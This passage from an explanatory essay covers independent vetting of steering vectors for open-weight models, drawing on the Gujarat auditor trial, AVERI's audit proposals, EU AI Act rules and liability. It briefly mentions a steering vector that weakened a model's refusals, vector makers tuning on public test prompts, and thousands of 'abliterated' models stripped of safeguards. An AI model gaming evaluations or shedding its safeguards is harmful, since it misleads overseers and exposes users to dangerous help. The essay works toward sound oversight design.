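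Nvidia's promises still stand, but Jensen Huang, who made some of them as chief executive and strongly supported open models, resigned in November, as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that his company would keep fighting for open-source AI. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

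The conflict in vetting would arise because Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. Suppose a vector for Nemotron and a vector for Alibaba's Qwen each make their model answer 5 percentage points more harmful requests. If the hub put a warning on only the Qwen vector, users would conclude that Nemotron was safer to steer. Testing Nemotron vectors first, so that they get their badges months earlier, would be a less obvious bias but could have a similar effect.

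Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to do this, and any owner with commercial interests would raise the same question. That question is a good reason to separate testing from hosting. The hub could display signed audit records from outside vetters under one published rule for all models. Because a record identifies the files by their hashes, other hubs could display it too, and a vetter who suspected unfair treatment could publish it elsewhere.

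### The Gujarat trial: what happens when the audited firm doesn't choose the auditor

An outside vetter can lose its independence if the people it checks also pay it. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to submit a yearly audit, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

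The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings, typically within ten days or so. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
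- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, Duflo and colleagues calculated for each pollutant

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

If the auditor reports 90, the engineers find 110 and back-check readings have a standard deviation of 40, the error is −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation allows errors to be averaged across pollutants measured in different units.

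Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

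Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. They could compare each firm with itself because some firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, audited factories in both groups at the same time. A reputable auditor can therefore give unreliable results under a bad contract.

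The trial can't show which part of the new rules mattered most, because every factory in the new group was subject to all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements, and a higher fee would not by itself stop an auditor from taking a bribe. They also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

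### How far the Gujarat results apply to steering vectors

Back-checks should work even better for steering vectors than for factories, because a vector and a model file stay the same. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer can get different readings. If a central body rechecked a random 20% of audit records, a vetter who invented *n* results would go undetected with probability 0.8ⁿ, or about 11% for ten invented results.

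Factories knew when the auditor would visit and could run cleaner that day. If the test prompts were public, the maker of a vector could similarly tune it on them. The central body should therefore keep some prompts secret until after the test, even though this makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work immediately.

The fall in pollution is less likely to carry over to steering vectors. Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity, and the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report. Nobody has that power over the anonymous maker of a steering vector, who can ignore a bad result or upload the file under another name. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of factories in the trial submitted none in a given year. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

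The safest lesson is that a company should not choose its own vetter or pay it directly. A company that wants an approved vector for its chatbot would be tempted to shop for a lenient vetter, as the factories did. It could instead pay a fixed fee into a common fund, whose managers would assign a vetter at random. The fee has to cover the actual cost of the vetting. If a vetter offers the full battery of tests for less than the human ratings for a single test would cost, the buyer should check that people actually did the ratings.

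### Where the money could come from

AI testers get most of their money from philanthropy and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that payments from AI companies can turn audits into rubber stamps, as happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. They list several alternatives, including payments by insurers, funds run by regulators, contributions from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on which would work.

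Most makers of steering vectors earn nothing from them, so charging them for testing would mainly reduce the number of vectors they submit. The businesses that use vectors have more money and more to lose. Nvidia says over 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. If one in a hundred paid $200 a year, a testing fund would collect $400,000 a year, enough for a small team and its computing costs. But companies could use the published results without paying, so a voluntary fund might collect much less.

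Insurers have reason to want accurate results, since they pay when something goes wrong. They are unlikely to be interested in a hobbyist's vector, but they might ask a company for audit records before insuring its steered chatbot.

Donors can pay for the first few years. In January, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) covered the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage leads. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, but a vetter with industry donors should still name them so that readers of its results can judge for themselves.

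### What the AVERI proposal offers vetters of steering vectors

AVERI wants independent auditors to examine the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors see confidential information, check each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with agreed standards. Their proposal covers closed-weight models and the companies that build them, and they note that only part of it applies to open-weight models.

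One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception by the company. A vetter of steering vectors can avoid much of this reliance from the start by testing a vector's behaviour directly, but still needs evidence for the maker's statements about how it was produced.

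The rules on independence would transfer easily to vector vetting. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The most common conflict of interest among vector vetters may be less formal, since many people who can test a vector also develop vectors or steering tools. A vetter should at least disclose such work and leave direct competitors' vectors to someone else.

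Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Software could do much of this for steering vectors. If an audit record lists version 1.4 of a steering tool and the user has version 3.0, the tool can display a warning that the audit doesn't cover this setup.

Finally, they propose accrediting auditors and creating a non-profit body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. That would be excessive for the small community that now shares vectors. Random back-checks provide some of the same protection at a lower cost, because they test a vetter's results instead of its credentials.

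### Legal duties fall on developers rather than makers of vectors

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed, so the code leaves out several important developers of open-weight models.

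Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider under the Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this should happen when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Steering falls far below that threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Someone who makes a steering vector from 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each runs 100,000 tokens through the model, less than a hundred-millionth of the number used in training.

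The threshold makes sense for retraining, where more computation often means a bigger change, but it is of little use for steering. The self-awareness vector tested by Li and colleagues greatly weakened one model's refusals, although making such a vector takes very little computation. A rule meant to cover steering would have to refer to its effects on the model, which someone would have to measure.

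A company that offers a steered model to the public differs from the hobbyist who made the vector because it chose the vector, set the strength and has customers whom the result may harm. General rules on consumer protection or negligence might therefore apply to it. An audit record could help the company show that it took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues expect audits of AI developers to help businesses that rely on them in this way.

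Contracts could also extend vetting without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health care. A hospital could similarly require its supplier to disclose every steering vector in its assistant and provide independent test results for each. The vector's maker would have no new duty, but suppliers would have a reason to prefer vectors with good records.

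### Gatekeeping against small makers

Testing requirements usually favour those who can afford the tests. Brundage and colleagues concede that small start-ups might abandon a product launch if they had to pay for even a basic audit. A hobbyist who makes steering vectors would give up much sooner. If a hub hid every untested vector, it might be left with a few hundred approved vectors from large companies and lose most of the experiments that make sharing worthwhile.

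The developer of a program that removes models' safeguards complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" now has the power to decide what is acceptable (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). He was talking about the big AI companies, but a central vetting body could become another such entity.

A hub can avoid most of this by keeping untested vectors available with a clear label, and by paying for tests from the common fund once a vector has many users. Vetters can also publish measurements and leave verdicts to user communities. An unknown maker would still lose some downloads because of the label. That seems acceptable in exchange for telling users the truth, provided that any maker can ask for a test and get it without waiting a year.

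### False assurance

A company that sees a "vetted" badge next to a vector may skip the tests it would otherwise have run on its own customers' questions. In Gujarat, the old audits were worse than no audits for anyone who believed them, because nearly a third reported polluting factories as clean.

Even an honest test of a steering vector can mislead if people apply the results to a whole product. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a system from one of its components. If a vetter tests only the steered model, it might pass every test and then behave differently in a service that adds long instructions, searches the web and remembers earlier conversations.

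Better wording would prevent some of these mistakes. "Tested on 300 harmful requests in English at strength 1" is harder to misread than "safe". The hub could show what wasn't tested as prominently as what was, and a company should repeat the most important tests in its finished service. Some people will still read only the badge. Whether vetting makes them safer overall depends on how many bad vectors it catches and how much less careful it makes them, and nobody has measured either.

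### Liability

The maker of a vector might sue a vetter over a damaging report, and a user might sue over a fault the vetter missed. Large auditors can buy insurance, but a single lawsuit could end a volunteer project even if the volunteers won.

Casper and colleagues point out that it is also difficult to determine who is accountable for harm, because open-weight models often pass through many hands, sometimes in different countries. Suppose a steered assistant tells a farmer how to spray a pesticide but omits the safety warning. The model's developer, the maker of the vector, the hub, the vetter and the company that runs the assistant all contributed.

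Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith auditors who follow established good practice, but they add that injured people must still have someone to hold responsible. Until such a law exists, vetters can reduce their risk by working through an organisation instead of as individuals, publishing their methods and stating precisely what they tested. For example, if the record lists Hindi as untested, the company has little excuse for relying on that record in Hindi.

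### People who want the safeguards gone

Voluntary vetting can't restrain someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards. The number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which people have altered to stop refusing, has grown quickly:

| Date | Models listed as abliterated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | WXXI News |
| By the start of October 2026 | More than 8,000 | CBS News |
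| November 2026 | More than 9,000 | Harabor and colleagues |

The October figure comes from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These counts are only a rough guide to how many distinct models exist, because they depend on what uploaders write, can include several copies of the same model, and miss models altered by other methods or listed under other names. They also don't show how many people use the models or for what purpose.

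Some of those purposes are legitimate. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of possible terrorist attacks. It also mentions reports of people seeking help with bombs and scams. A hub can restrict models made for harmful purposes, but it can't delete the copies on people's computers. Nobody who wants such a model would submit a steering vector for vetting or stop using it because of a bad result.

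Compulsory vetting would have the same difficulty unless governments also controlled what people run on their own machines. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that they help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights could just as well make safeguards harder to develop.

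Vetting can still help people who want to keep the safeguards but might lose them by accident. The thousands of altered models don't make such accidents less likely.
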